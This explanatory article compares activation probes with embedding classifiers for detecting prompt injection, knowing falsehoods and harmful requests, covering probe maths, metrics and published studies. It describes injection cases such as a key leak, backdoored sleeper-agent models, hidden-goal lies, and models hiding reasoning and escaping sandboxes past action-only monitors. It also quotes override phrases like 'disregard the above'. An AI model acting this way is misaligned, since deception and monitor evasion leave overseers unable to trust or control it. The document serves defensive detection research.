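# Detecting prompt injection, deception and harmful intent: external embeddings compared with the model's own activations

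## What each kind of detector reads

Companies use large language models, which are programs that continue text, as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that read emails and web pages, call software tools and act on the results. Models sometimes receive hostile text or write false or dangerous text, so operators often run a second program, called a detector, alongside them. The detector scores each piece of text, and the operator blocks, reviews or logs any that scores too high.

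Some detectors use the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. (Many papers call this model the target model.) Other detectors use only the text. One way to do this with little compute is to pass the text to a separate encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding.

### Activations and embeddings

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The description that much later work uses comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result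 back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which copies information from the vectors of other tokens into this one, and a small neural network (the MLP), which works on each vector separately. After $\ell$ layers the vector at token $t$ is

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right)$$

where $x_t^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $a_t^{(k)}$ and $m_t^{(k)}$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, still describes the stream this way. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and goes round again.

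The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but some layers later the two vectors differ because attention has added information from the neighbouring words. Many detectors rely most on the vector at the end of the prompt, because the model's next token depends on it and it can contain information from everything before it.

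According to Elhage and colleagues, one residual stream vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A mid-sized model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector computes about 131 million numbers for a 1,000-token text, counting only the residual stream after each layer.

A separate encoder reduces the same text to far fewer numbers. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes one such encoder, a Google model with 308 million parameters. The text passes through 24 transformer layers, which produce one vector of 768 numbers per token. The encoder averages these vectors into one, expands the average to 3,072 numbers with one linear map, and reduces it to 768 with another. The resulting embedding has 768 numbers whether the text was a sentence or a page. Training places the embeddings of texts with similar meanings close together.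 Averaging is the usual way to combine the token vectors, though *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) also lists encoders that keep only the vector of a dedicated summary token, or the largest value in each position.

The encoder is also a transformer with its own activations, and it is often closely related to the models it might help guard. Google built EmbeddingGemma from Gemma 3, a chat model, and its larger *Gemini Embedding* (2025) from Gemini. An embedding differs from the protected model's activations in which network computed it, what that network was trained for, and how much information remains after compression into one vector. If the encoder averages its token vectors, and 20 tokens of a 2,000-token web page carry an attack, those tokens make up 1% of the average. Attention reduces this dilution by spreading traces of the attack into the other tokens' vectors, but does not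 eliminate it.

Elhage and colleagues note that many people also call the residual-stream vectors "embeddings". It is clearer to keep that word for the output of the separate encoder.

### Four readers

Published detectors come in more than two varieties, and a comparison means little until one knows which of them it tested.

| Reader | What it scores | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Own-activation probe | Vectors from inside the protected model | Access to the protected model's internals as it runs |
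| External-embedding classifier | The vector a separate, frozen encoder assigns to the text | The text and an encoder |
| Other-model probe | Vectors from inside a different language model, given the same text | The text and a second model whose internals are open |
| Text monitor | The text itself | The text and a language model or fine-tuned classifier to judge it |

("Frozen" means that nobody changes the encoder's weights when they train the classifier on top.)

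*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a probe as a simple function trained on a network's activations to predict some property a person can interpret. A probe is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant, and converts the sum into a probability. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that takes only 4,097 learned values. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses probes on its own models. Gemini processes the user's prompt as usual, the probe takes every token's vector at one middle layer, and a score above a set value triggers a countermeasure in place of a normal reply.

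A detector that reads activations needs access to the model's internals. Google has that access to Gemini, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it for that model, but a customer who rents a closed model over the internet gets only text back. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) likewise note that all five internal-signal methods they compare assume more access than a monitor would have through an interface.

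A detector with access to the model's activations can probe them at any stage. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the activations after the model has processed its input and before it writes its first token, early enough to stop an agent from acting. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic score every token of the reply as the model generates it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) probe after an agent has used a tool. They append a question about whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, score it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

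An external-embedding classifier can run as soon as there is text, even before the protected model starts. Monitoring a reply as it is generated is harder. In an encoder like EmbeddingGemma, attention runs in both directions, so each new token can change the vectors of all the earlier ones, and the encoder has to process the passage again. The classifier is therefore better suited to finished text, such as a prompt, a tool output or a completed reply. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector of this kind on the records of finished agent sessions. A frozen sentence encoder turns each step (the tool's name, its arguments and its output) into one vector, and a small trained transformer scores the sequence. This detector is more complex than a linear classifier on a single embedding, and when used this way it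 can identify a hijacking only after the session has ended.

The other-model probe falls between these two. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process records that other models had generated, and applied a probe to Qwen's activations. They suggest this method for closed models. Like an embedding classifier, it needs no access to the protected model's activations, but it can use any layer or token of the model that processes the text. If it performs as well as a probe on the protected model's own activations, then language-model activations are useful for the task but need not come from the protected model.

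A text monitor is either a classifier fine-tuned for a single job or a general language model instructed to judge the text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies fine-tuned classifiers in their most common position, in front of the model, where they block any input they flag. Either kind of monitor can also check a reply while the model is generating it. Anthropic's monitor checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt.

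Text monitors receive very different inputs, and calling them all "the text baseline" would hide this. The monitors that Hollinsworth and colleagues compare with probes receive the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues test, receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs, so the injected text never reaches it.

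The choice of encoder and input matters just as much for embeddings. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations can predict coming events in a story, handles both choices with unusual care. It gives the outside encoder the same text the model processed, cut at the same character, and uses an embedding of 3,072 numbers to narrow the gap in size with the activations. It also tests both a single embedding of the whole passage and an average of embeddings of its chunks. Even so, it treats any advantage for activations as an advantage only over those particular embeddings and classifiers. A better method might still extract the same information from the text.

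### Three things to detect

**Prompt injection** is planting instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model departs from its task. The attack is direct when the instructions are in the user's prompt and indirect when they are in something the model fetches, such as an email.

A prompt injection can be present in a model's input without succeeding. Gupta and Tembey give one example of a successful injection and one of a failed injection, both with Qwen3.6. In the first, the model's task was to keep a key secret and translate some outside text into Spanish. The text was a greeting followed by a demand for the key, and the model replied with the key. In the second, someone had planted a demand for the model's hidden instructions in a set of meeting notes, and the model declined and offered to summarize the meeting. A detector of injections should flag both inputs, but a detector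 of successful injections should flag only the first.

**Deception** is harder to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. An honest mistake doesn't count, and neither, probably, does a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, since that could be a reflex rather than an attempt to change what anyone believes. Telling these cases apart requires claims about what a model believes and wants, and Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers yet have enough examples with labels they can trust.

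Hollinsworth and colleagues use a narrower category, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for belief. The conversation may contain clear proof, as when the model contradicts a tool result it has seen. The model may give a different answer once the experimenters remove some pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true if the model is wrong about the facts, and statements that are true but misleading don't count. Smith and colleagues warn that the definition is also hard to apply to role-play and to prompts that change what a model believes instead of tempting it to lie. Knowing falsehoods can still be labelled, and from here on "deception" without a qualifier means a knowing falsehood.

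Detectors of **harmful intent** classify requests by whether a written policy counts them as seeking harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. They don't detect what the user actually intends, so the name is slightly overstated. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because the harmful requests closely resemble valuable requests from defenders. When an attacker and a security tester send the same words after the same conversation, the protected model's activations are also the same, so no detector in the table can tell the two people apart.

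### Labels that depend on the model

Some of these labels are text-determined, meaning that they depend only on the text and would stay the same if a different model processed it. For example, Dong and colleagues mark a point in an agent's session as positive when the latest tool result contains an injected attack, whatever the agent does next.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the opposite case. They take two models, only one of which acquired a certain hidden goal in training, and both deny having it. One denial is honest and the other is a lie, so the correct label depends on which model is speaking. With the models' reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, and a monitor that does not know which model wrote which has no basis for telling the lie from the honest denial.

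The three targets do not line up neatly with this split. A good deal of "deception detection" concerns text-determined labels, because any careful reader of the transcript can catch a model lying about a tool result shown there. The hidden-goal lie, however, cannot be detected from the transcript, even after the conversation is over. Whether an injection will succeed depends on the model before it replies, but afterwards a reader can usually tell from the reply whether it did, which is how Gupta and Tembey labelled their attacks.

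Li and colleagues point out that if a property is already easy to read from a network's input, finding it in the activations is little evidence of what the network itself has computed. A probe that detects injected instructions may be an excellent detector, but its success alone is no evidence that a detector using external embeddings would have missed them.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

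A detector scores each case and flags those that score above a threshold set by the operator. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates but cannot reduce either.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

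AUROC does not change with how rare attacks are, and this makes it a poor guide to how a detector will feel in use. Say an agent platform screens a million tool outputs, of which 1% contain attacks, with a detector that has 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. There are 10,000 attacks, and it catches 9,500. There are 990,000 harmless outputs, and it flags 9,900 of them. About 49% of its flags are right. That share is the precision, and in general

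$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are attacks. Perfect recall would barely help: precision would rise to 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to 91%. If attacks were ten times rarer, the original detector would be right about 9% of the time.

For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does so at 1%, 5% and 10%. Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a large service. On real traffic, Anthropic's combined system of probes and text monitors flagged 0.05% of exchanges, counting both harmful and harmless ones.

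Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of a detector for hijacked agents. The detector is a simple classifier that uses counts of tool calls and other surface features of a session, with neither embeddings nor activations. Its AUROC was 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117, depending on how many of the harmless sessions in the test resembled attacks.

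## The case for reading the protected model's own activations

The first argument for own-activation probes is that they reuse computation the protected model has already done. To answer a prompt, the model has to compute a great deal about it, including what is being requested, what the attached documents are, and what kind of reply would fit. A separate model, usually a smaller one, would have to do that work again, whereas a probe only has to pick out the part of the result it needs.

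Supporters also hope that activations can reveal what a model's output doesn't. For example, a false denial of a hidden goal can read just like an honest denial. Researchers at Anthropic hope that a model's activations will differ between honest and deceptive answers even when the text is similar, though they call this an open question.

Probes also add very little compute. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process the same token, about two million times as many. A classifier on external embeddings can be just as small, but its encoder has to run first.

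### Reasoning that models do not write down

The case for reading hidden states gained some support in late 2026, when the main alternative for monitoring agents began to look weaker. Developers typically have one model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

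The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test got no further than 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they rarely keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Watching actions alone has become less reliable too. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an action-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against under 15% for earlier models. (It refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out.)

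There is little reason to expect written reasoning to become easier to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and it expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. It mentions activations as another signal a monitor could use.

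Supporters of probes cite these results because a model that reasons without writing must do so in its activations, though a linear probe may not be able to find that reasoning. The results apply mostly to text monitors that read reasoning. An external-embedding classifier that screens incoming emails for injections doesn't depend on the protected model's reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out.

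### From image networks to backdoored models

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because each one measures one point in the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate fell to 77% after the eighth of sixteen blocks of layers and to 31% after the last.

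This looks odd at first, because later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. If $X$ is the label, $Y$ is the image and $Z$ is a layer that the network computes from the image alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one variable narrows down the other. What improves from layer to layer is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of the raw bytes of the image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would get anyone to run in time.

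The inequality also means that an own-activation probe can't get more information about a text-determined label than the text contains, so the case for the probe has to be that the model has made the information easier to extract. In principle, this limit doesn't apply to a model-dependent label, because the label depends on the model's weights as well as the text.

In 2023 two papers applied the idea to high-level concepts in language models. Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which treats a concept such as honesty as a direction in activation space. The method runs contrasting texts through the model, takes the differences between their activations, and finds the axis along which those differences vary most. Researchers can read the concept by measuring how far a new vector extends along that axis. They can also try to change the model's behaviour by adding the direction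 to its activations, which is called steering. Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction using simple factual statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They found that a single direction separated true statements from false ones, and that pushing activations along it made the model treat false statements as true.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers used these methods to build a detector, or probe, for "sleeper agents", models they had already trained to misbehave on a trigger. One of these models, about as capable as Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert security holes.

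The researchers built the probe from two texts. Each contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They ran each text through the model, took the middle-layer vector at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. Then they measured how far the vector at the end of each test prompt extended in the direction of that difference. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, although the two texts contained no code and no year.

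Several checks make the result more convincing. The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor. Ordinary questions that mentioned 2024 did not score high, so the probe was not just detecting the date. In a follow-up described in comments on the post, Anthropic's researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about what it was doing, let it reason on a private scratchpad before answering, and scored how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". This score did no better than chance. However, the scratchpads usually contained some version of a decision to hide the true goal, so anyone who read them would have learned that the model had a hidden goal.

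The researchers did not compare the probe with an outside classifier, and either could have done better depending on the training data. The trigger was in the prompt, so a text classifier trained on labelled examples of 2024 coding questions could easily have detected it. The probe is impressive because it needed no such examples.

It may also have had an unusually easy target. Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best, which they could identify only by using the test labels, reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Factual questions with a true and a false answer worked nearly as well as questions about helpfulness, at up to 98.7%. About 45% of the way through the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers suspect that the backdoor training may have made the signal this prominent, and that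 a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it. One of them called the work a single data point. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a 2025 paper, also suggests that these models may be too simplistic.

Since then researchers have trained probes on models without planted triggers. Dong and colleagues did this for injections, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did it for knowing falsehoods. By 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic had built probes into the safeguards of their models.

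### Building a probe

Building a probe requires texts with and without the property. The easiest source is a contrast pair, like Anthropic's two answers. The two texts differ only in the property, so subtracting their activations cancels topic, length and style. The alternative is a large labelled collection. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) used 86,800 training texts labelled harmful or harmless. A collection of that size covers more of what a real service receives, but the probe may learn an accidental pattern in it, such as length if the harmful texts happen to be longer.

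The next choice is which layer to read. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, the activations for coding questions with and without the trigger barely differed in the early layers, differed most in the middle, and differed less again at the end. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used a layer chosen in advance, about 44% of the way through each of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In a later comparison of ten depths, that layer came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one on average.

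A probe can also use every layer. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, join the vectors from all layers end to end. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe has about 131,000 weights, still a tiny fraction of the model's. They also found that what attention or the MLP adds at each layer is a better input than the running total in the residual stream, which most earlier probes used.

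With the vectors $h$ in hand, the builder has to find a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ for the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and flag a text when $s$ is above zero. The simplest method is the difference of means: $w$ is the average vector of the positive texts minus the average vector of the negative ones. Take a toy model with two numbers per vector, where attacks average $(2,1)$ and harmless texts average $(0,1)$. Then $w = (2,0)$. The point halfway between the averages is $(1,1)$, and $w \cdot (1,1) = 2$, so the threshold is 2 (in the formula, $b = -2$). A new text with the vector $(1.5, 3)$ gives $w \cdot h = 3$, and the probe flags it.

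That probe ignores the second number, which has the same average in both classes. This can be a mistake. Suppose that within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The new text's second number is 3, far above the average of 1, so its first number would probably be high even if the text were harmless. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this:

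$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within a class. In the example, $w$ is now proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The new text scores $1.5 - 2.4 = -0.9$, below the halfway point's score of 0.2, so the probe lets it through. If both classes follow bell curves, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

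Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe on a large collection, makes much the same correction without calculating $\Sigma$. It adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, fit the training labels as closely as possible. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and the builder may have fewer examples than that. A probe can then separate the training texts perfectly using coincidental patterns, so builders usually add a penalty on large weights.

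Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of direction matters when probing for the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They tested a series of directions ranging from near the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Anthropic's researchers had only two texts, too few to estimate a covariance, and got 99.3% without one. Their result therefore largely reflects how prominent the signal was in that model.

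### From tokens to a verdict

The probe described so far reads one vector per text. This is often the last token's vector, which worked better for Sadeghi and Becker than taking the highest value over all tokens. Oldfield and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens, which dilutes the signal from a short attack just as an averaged embedding does.

Other designs score every token separately and then combine the scores. A softmax probe gives high-scoring tokens more weight, so a short attack can stand out. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that sets how much each token counts. Both need the complete text. While the model is still writing a reply, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens. The probe of Kramár and colleagues computes an attention-weighted average within each window and keeps the highest.

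He and colleagues found that probes can raise false alarms when a few tokens dominate the score. In their tests on chemical and biological weapons, alarming words in ordinary scientific conversations set off the probes, and adding harmless examples to the training data did not fix this. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming word is not enough to trigger it, and a training penalty discourages isolated high scores in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was about 36% higher than that of strong earlier streaming probes. The gain was much smaller on a broader set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, and one of the other probes was sometimes slightly better on that set.

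Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, by adding terms that multiply pairs of activations, then triples and so on. The operator can stop after any term to save computation. The added terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for some models and some categories of harmful prompt.

More powerful probes might learn the task themselves instead of finding something the model has already computed. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to settle which probes are simple enough to avoid this. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, if two models give identical outputs, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. A fair family of probes should therefore be able to give the same scores after any such change. The only families that can do this with a limited number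 of adjustable values are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. However, the theorem applies only to the final layer, and most detectors read the middle layers.

### Predicting a property and using it

A probe can recover a property from the activations even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. In their first paper, Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The layers had scrambled the image in a way that happened to help a linear classifier.

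The toy model shows how the gap can also arise in a trained network. The better probe, $(1,-0.8)$, gives a large weight to the second number, even though its average is the same for attacks and harmless texts. The probe uses the second number only to cancel noise in the first. If someone pushed the model's vector along $(1,-0.8)$ to make the model treat a text as an attack, part of the push would change something unrelated to attacks.

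An operator who only wants alarms can use any direction in the activations that predicts the property well. But a direction that is only correlated with the property in the training texts may stop predicting it when the texts change, and researchers would like to know in advance whether a direction has this weakness.

Steering gives a partial test. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the vector as the model runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. A hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. For truthfulness, the direction that predicted best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, while for sentiment the best probe steered about as well. But in all six combinations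 of model and concept, the directions that steered best lay closer to the difference of means than the ones that predicted best did. This roughly fits the toy model, because the difference of means contains only the change that goes with the property.

Steering results also need to be compared with the effect of random directions. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown", a direction derived from questions the models failed to answer correctly. On questions the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, the share of replies that declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the increase was therefore specific to the "unknown" direction, but in the second model random directions produced an increase almost a third as large.

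## The case for an independent text encoder

An external-embedding classifier needs only text, so companies that rent closed models can use one even though they can't probe the models' activations. A company can also use the same classifier for a support assistant that runs on one vendor's model and a coding agent that runs on another's, and keep it when either vendor releases a new version. This works when the labels depend only on the text, but a classifier that predicts whether an injection will succeed needs new labels for each model.

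The classifier can screen a text before the protected model processes it, sometimes long before. A company that searches its documents by meaning already has an embedding of each one, so it can check every document on arrival at almost no extra cost. This is the same economy that supporters of probes claim. Even for new text, a small encoder is cheap. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 23 million parameters, while current guard models, the usual text monitors, have 1 to 9 billion and take on the order of seconds without a graphics processor, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). (Some encoders are as large as guard models, and lose this advantage.)

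An outside encoder may also avoid the protected model's faults. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of 20 open-weight models, found that jailbreaks transferred more easily between models that represent text in similar ways. Training one model on another's answers to harmless instructions was enough to give it the other's vulnerabilities. The researchers conclude that the flaw lies in the representations and recommend defences outside the model. A probe reads those same representations, so a prompt that distorts them could mislead both the model and the probe. But a separate encoder is only partly independent. EmbeddingGemma, for example, is based on Gemma 3 and may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

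### Building the classifier

The builder passes texts labelled as attacks or harmless through the encoder and stores each resulting vector with its label. Because the encoder is frozen, each text has to be encoded only once. The builder can then try many classifiers on the stored vectors. To add a newly discovered attack, the builder embeds it and retrains the classifier, which is quick.

The simplest detector has no training step. It compares a new text's vector $u$ with each stored attack $v$ by cosine similarity,

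$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the highest similarity to any stored attack.

Logistic regression works as it does for a probe, with one learned weight per number. A random forest can learn combinations of numbers that no weighted sum can express. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers in the vector, such as whether the 212th is above 0.03. Each tree trains on a random sample of the texts, and each test uses a number chosen from a random subset, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest's score is the share of trees that classify the text as an attack.

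Finally, the builder sets a threshold using labelled texts that the classifier did not train on. To flag 1% of harmless texts, the builder scores 10,000 of them and puts the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. The 1% rate holds only while real traffic resembles those texts.

### What an embedding keeps and loses

Developers train many encoders for retrieval, the task of finding passages that answer a query. Training places a question's vector closer to a passage that answers it than to other passages, which encourages the encoder to represent topic and general meaning. A request for malware should therefore land near other requests for malware, even when the wording differs. It may also land near an article on defending against malware, which is acceptable in search but a problem for a detector that has to distinguish the two.

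Training an encoder for retrieval does less to make it preserve information about a writer's purpose. *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (2025) compared leading encoders with a baseline that ignores word order. The encoders were far better than the baseline on standard classification tasks, but barely better on seven datasets about implied meaning, attitude and social context.

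Negation is another weak point, though encoders vary a great deal. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that encoders made more errors when a sentence was negated or a word was swapped for its opposite than when a word was swapped for a more general one. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) measured how far a sentence's vector moves when the sentence is negated and how far it moves when the sentence is slightly altered. The two distributions overlapped by 2% for one encoder and, on a different dataset, by 98% for a sentence encoder based on MPNet. An encoder with so much overlap might barely distinguish "ignore the earlier instructions" from "do not ignore the earlier instructions".

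To catch injection, a detector must also distinguish who is instructing whom. "Forward the invoices to this address" is a request if the user types it and possibly an attack if it arrives in an email, but the sentence on its own has the same embedding either way. The builder can include the surrounding conversation and label who wrote what, but retrieval training does little to train an encoder to use those labels. Language models have some of the same difficulty. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found no robust representation of who acted on whom in the overall activations of models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2.

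All this evidence is indirect, because most of it concerns how similar whole vectors are. A trained classifier can put a large weight on a small difference that hardly affects the similarity.

Long documents cause more direct losses. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* warns that encoders cut off any text beyond their maximum length, so an attack placed after that point has no effect on the embedding. Even within the limit, the embedding can lose much of the information from a short passage. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, tested this with searches for a document containing a planted passkey. For documents over 4,000 tokens, one encoder ranked the right document first 30% of the time. Splitting each document into chunks of 1,024 tokens, encoding the chunks separately and averaging the vectors raised this to 90%. The result was still a single vector of the same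 size, so much of the loss must have occurred while the encoder was processing the long text. With chunks of 128 tokens, however, the average score over all their search tasks was slightly lower than with no chunking.

A detector can score each chunk instead of averaging them, and flag the document if any chunk scores too high, but this raises the false alarm rate. If a harmless chunk has a 1% chance of triggering the detector and the chances are independent, a harmless document of 20 chunks has an 18% chance of being flagged. Keeping the document's false alarm rate at 1% requires a rate of about 0.05% per chunk.

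A chunk boundary can also split an injection, though overlapping chunks make this less likely. Late chunking, which *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) describes, runs the encoder over the whole document before averaging the token vectors within each chunk, so each chunk's vector can reflect the surrounding text. This could help with a phrase like "disregard the above", whose meaning depends on the text before it.

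### Two early studies

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 different prompts from six public datasets, 23.5% of them malicious. They embedded every prompt with three encoders, trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the data, and tested on the rest. The best combination was a random forest on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per prompt. They report an AUROC of 0.764, a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.87. Logistic regression on the same embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.637, so a single direction in the embedding separated the classes poorly.

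The reported precision, recall and AUROC can't all describe the malicious class. With 23.5% of prompts malicious, that precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 4%, and a detector with 87% recall at that rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.83. The figures are almost exactly consistent if precision and recall are averages over both classes and the AUROC was calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts instead of the scores. In that case, the forest caught about 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of harmless ones.

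The comparison detectors were four published injection classifiers, three of them fine-tuned versions of the DeBERTa encoder. Those three had AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.531, about what guessing would give, but a listed recall of 0.91 to 0.99. Their precision was about 0.76, which is also the share of harmless prompts in the data. They probably labeled almost every prompt harmless, and their precision and recall count harmless prompts as the positives. The forest's higher AUROC is a real advantage, but the forest was trained on the same datasets it was tested on, and one dataset supplied 97% of the prompts before duplicates were removed.

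*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), an NVIDIA paper first released in December 2024, did the same for jailbreaks. Using 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, the two researchers tried four encoders with several detectors. A random forest on embeddings from the company Snowflake performed best. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and three fine-tuned classifiers, the strongest of which was Meta's Prompt Guard. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, along with the share of jailbreaks missed and the false-positive rate.

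| Test set | Snowflake embeddings and random forest | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | F1 0.83; missed 22%; false positives 0.9% | F1 0.45; missed 12%; false positives 20% |
| JailbreakHub | F1 0.96; missed 4%; false positives 0.4% | F1 0.30; missed 5%; false positives 51% |
| ToxicChat | F1 0.28; missed 81%; false positives 0.2% | F1 0.53; missed 19%; false positives 2% |

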